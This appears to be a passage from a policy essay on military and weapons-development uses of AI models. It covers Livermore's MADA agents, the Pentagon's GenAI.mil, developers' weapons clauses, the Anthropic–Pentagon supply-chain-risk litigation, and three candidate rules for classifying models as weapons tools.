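*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes Livermore's system, MADA, which divides the work among several agents. One breaks the user's request into tasks, another edits the simulation's settings, and a third runs the jobs on a supercomputer. A fourth analyses the results and can train a surrogate model on them, typically using about 3,000 simulations. The surrogate gives an answer in about two microseconds, compared with five minutes for a simulation.

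In one demonstration, the language model examined the surrogate's graphs, judged which designs had worked and chose 20 more to try. By the ninth round, every design in the batch passed the threshold for ignition. These results were simulated, and Shachar and colleagues say real experiments would require further checks against measured data.

In both systems the language model plans the work and interprets the results, while the simulator supplies most of the physics. Los Alamos has published URSA's code, so anyone can build similar agents, but few people have a good nuclear weapon simulator or the test data to check it against. A rule that covered only the language model would miss the simulator and the test data, which are the hardest parts to replace.

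### The Pentagon's general AI platform

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday AI use, in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon cleared this version for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to the platform. By then, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly three million staff had used GenAI.mil, according to Fortune (2026).

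eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* lists administration, logistics, planning and policy as uses of ChatGPT Mil. Staff can upload files and build customised assistants. The main documented change is again the secure environment, and it is unclear whether the military versions refuse fewer requests than the public ones.

Most of this looks like office work. Someone who uses ChatGPT Mil to summarise a travel policy is not developing a weapon, but an engineer in the same office could upload an unclassified missile specification to the same service. Neither the product's name nor the fact that the customer is an armed force shows whether the service is being used for weapons development.

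### Weapons clauses in usage policies

Developers' usage policies are stricter about weapons than these deployments might suggest. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibited using Claude to design or produce weapons. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited developing, buying or using conventional or CBRN weapons, and required the company's approval for national security work. Google's general policy for generative AI more broadly prohibited dangerous or illegal activities.

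All three companies kept the option of working for governments. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses in January 2024 and can approve national security projects case by case. Google's policy allows exceptions if the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, and in February 2025 the company abandoned a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic introduced exceptions for selected government customers in 2024. These initially allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis but not designing or using weapons.

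Anthropic later relaxed its terms further. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic's national security terms still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Neither phrase obviously covers designing an ordinary missile or warhead. A company's published policy is a poor guide to what a government may do with a model, because a contract can replace the policy and the public rarely sees the contract.

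### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 it was using Claude widely on classified and unclassified networks, according to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). That January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would have removed Anthropic's two remaining prohibitions.

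Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", according to PBS. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

Hegseth then announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes his statement that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other language-model providers, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*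 (2026). The formal decision of 3 March covered the use of Claude in the department's systems, a much narrower restriction than a ban on all business with the company.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. It filed one case in a federal court in California and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

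In April the appeals court asked Anthropic and the government whether the company could affect how its models worked "before or after" they reached the Pentagon, according to an order quoted by Reason (2026). On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk. Eastman (2026) writes in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the court accepted Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

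On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company objects to a reading of the law that gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the decision conflicts with the California court's ruling on the other designation, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

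The ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic might not regain the Pentagon's business even if it wins. According to Stan, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that the company's return was not up for discussion.

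### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that a private company should not be able to decide which lawful military operations can go ahead. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and commanders need to know that their software will work when they depend on it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes several ways a supplier could limit an army's choices. Even a supplier with no bad intentions could build refusals into a model, change the model in an update, or withdraw it after the army has organised its work around it.

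Wei and Shu want armed forces to treat commercial models as replaceable parts and keep control of functions such as approvals, records and the choice of model version. An army that can switch models quickly has less reason to fear a supplier's conditions, and Wei and Shu do not conclude that suppliers must accept every use. Their proposal is conceptual, and they did not test how quickly a real military system could switch models. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude suggests that replacing it was not a small job.

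The form of access also affects how much power a supplier has. OpenAI cannot switch off o3 on Los Alamos's closed network, although it could refuse to provide a newer model. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers could block a request the same day. A buyer worried about interruptions could therefore ask for a fixed copy of the weights, as Los Alamos did, and accept the greater risk of theft.

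Anthropic's best argument is that both sides must agree to a contract. A developer knows where its model is unreliable and may reasonably refuse to let anyone use it to kill people without human control. The Pentagon can then buy from someone else, which is different from punishing the company for refusing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that other businesses could face the same treatment. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticises the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

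The government is justified in declining to buy a product with conditions it dislikes. The designation is harder to justify if those conditions were the only problem, because it also affects contractors that were content with them. It is easier to justify if Anthropic could disrupt a military system after delivery, which depends on how the Pentagon installed the model.

Legislators would be better placed than either party to set lasting limits, since a law applies to every supplier and the public can read it. But "any lawful use" restricts a government only as much as the law does, and the law barely covers AI in weapons design. Article 36 reviews examine the weapon rather than the design software, and California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Until legislators fill these gaps, a supplier's contract may be the only written limit on some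 uses, and it is a weak one because the government can switch to a supplier with fewer objections.

### Three rules for a change of category

Weapons rules could use one of three tests to decide whether a general-purpose model is a weapons-development tool: whether someone has modified it for weapons work, whether someone has connected it to weapons data or tools, or whether its user is a weapons maker. These tests give different results for the American deployments and for a case outside government. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report on a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, instead of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles.

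| Case | Modified for weapons work | Connected to weapons data or tools | User makes weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| URSA and MADA in the fusion tests | No | No | Yes |
| GenAI.mil | Unclear | For some tasks, perhaps | Partly |
| Claude Code in Yemen | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Los Alamos's proposed weapons models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The modification rule is the closest to existing export law, which covers software "specially designed or modified" for listed weapons. It works well when a laboratory trains a model on secret test results, because the weights may retain some of that information wherever the model is used next. But it would miss the Yemeni group, and it would miss o3 on Venado if Los Alamos left the weights unchanged. The rule also needs to define modification. If lifting refusals counted, the rule would cover Claude Mythos, whose approved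 users include biomedical researchers and people who defend computer networks. Limiting the rule to modifications "for weapons work" would exclude them, but officials would then have to judge the developer's intent.

A connection rule would cover o3 on Venado whether or not anyone had retrained it. It would also cover MADA if Livermore replaced the fusion simulator with one for warheads. The rule would apply to the combination of model, data and tools, so the laboratory would be responsible for that combination and the same model would remain an ordinary assistant everywhere else. A civil specialist model such as ESM3 would change category if a weapons programme connected it to data on pathogens the programme was trying to weaponise, but not if a hospital used it to study a vaccine.

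It is hard to decide which connections should count. A search assistant for a navy's archive might find missile manuals among millions of payroll records. The Yemeni group adapted an open-source autopilot, which becomes a weapons tool only when someone puts it in a missile. A workable rule would probably have to list particular kinds of data and software, such as weapons-test results and warhead simulators, and include a general clause for civil tools that someone is adapting for a weapon. Officials could check a laboratory's connections from its access records, but would have no such records for a group working in secret.

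The user rule is the simplest to apply to a known arms company or weapons laboratory, but it is also the least precise. It would classify an assistant as a weapons tool when a Lockheed Martin employee used it to write a job advertisement, or when a Los Alamos chemist used it to design a cancer treatment. At the Pentagon, it could cover 1.7 million people, most of whom do not develop weapons. In principle it would cover the Yemeni group, but it could be applied only after Anthropic had discovered what the group was doing, because people building illegal missiles are unlikely to disclose this when they open an account.

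Purpose-built tools such as Luminary's submarine model fall under all three rules from the start, so the choice of rule matters mainly for general-purpose models. The connection rule best fits the way laboratories seem to use these models. It needs to be combined with the modification rule, because a model trained on a secret archive retains what it learned even after it is disconnected. The user's identity is more useful as a reason to look closer. For example, a provider that learns its customer makes missiles can ask what the model will be connected to and for what purpose.
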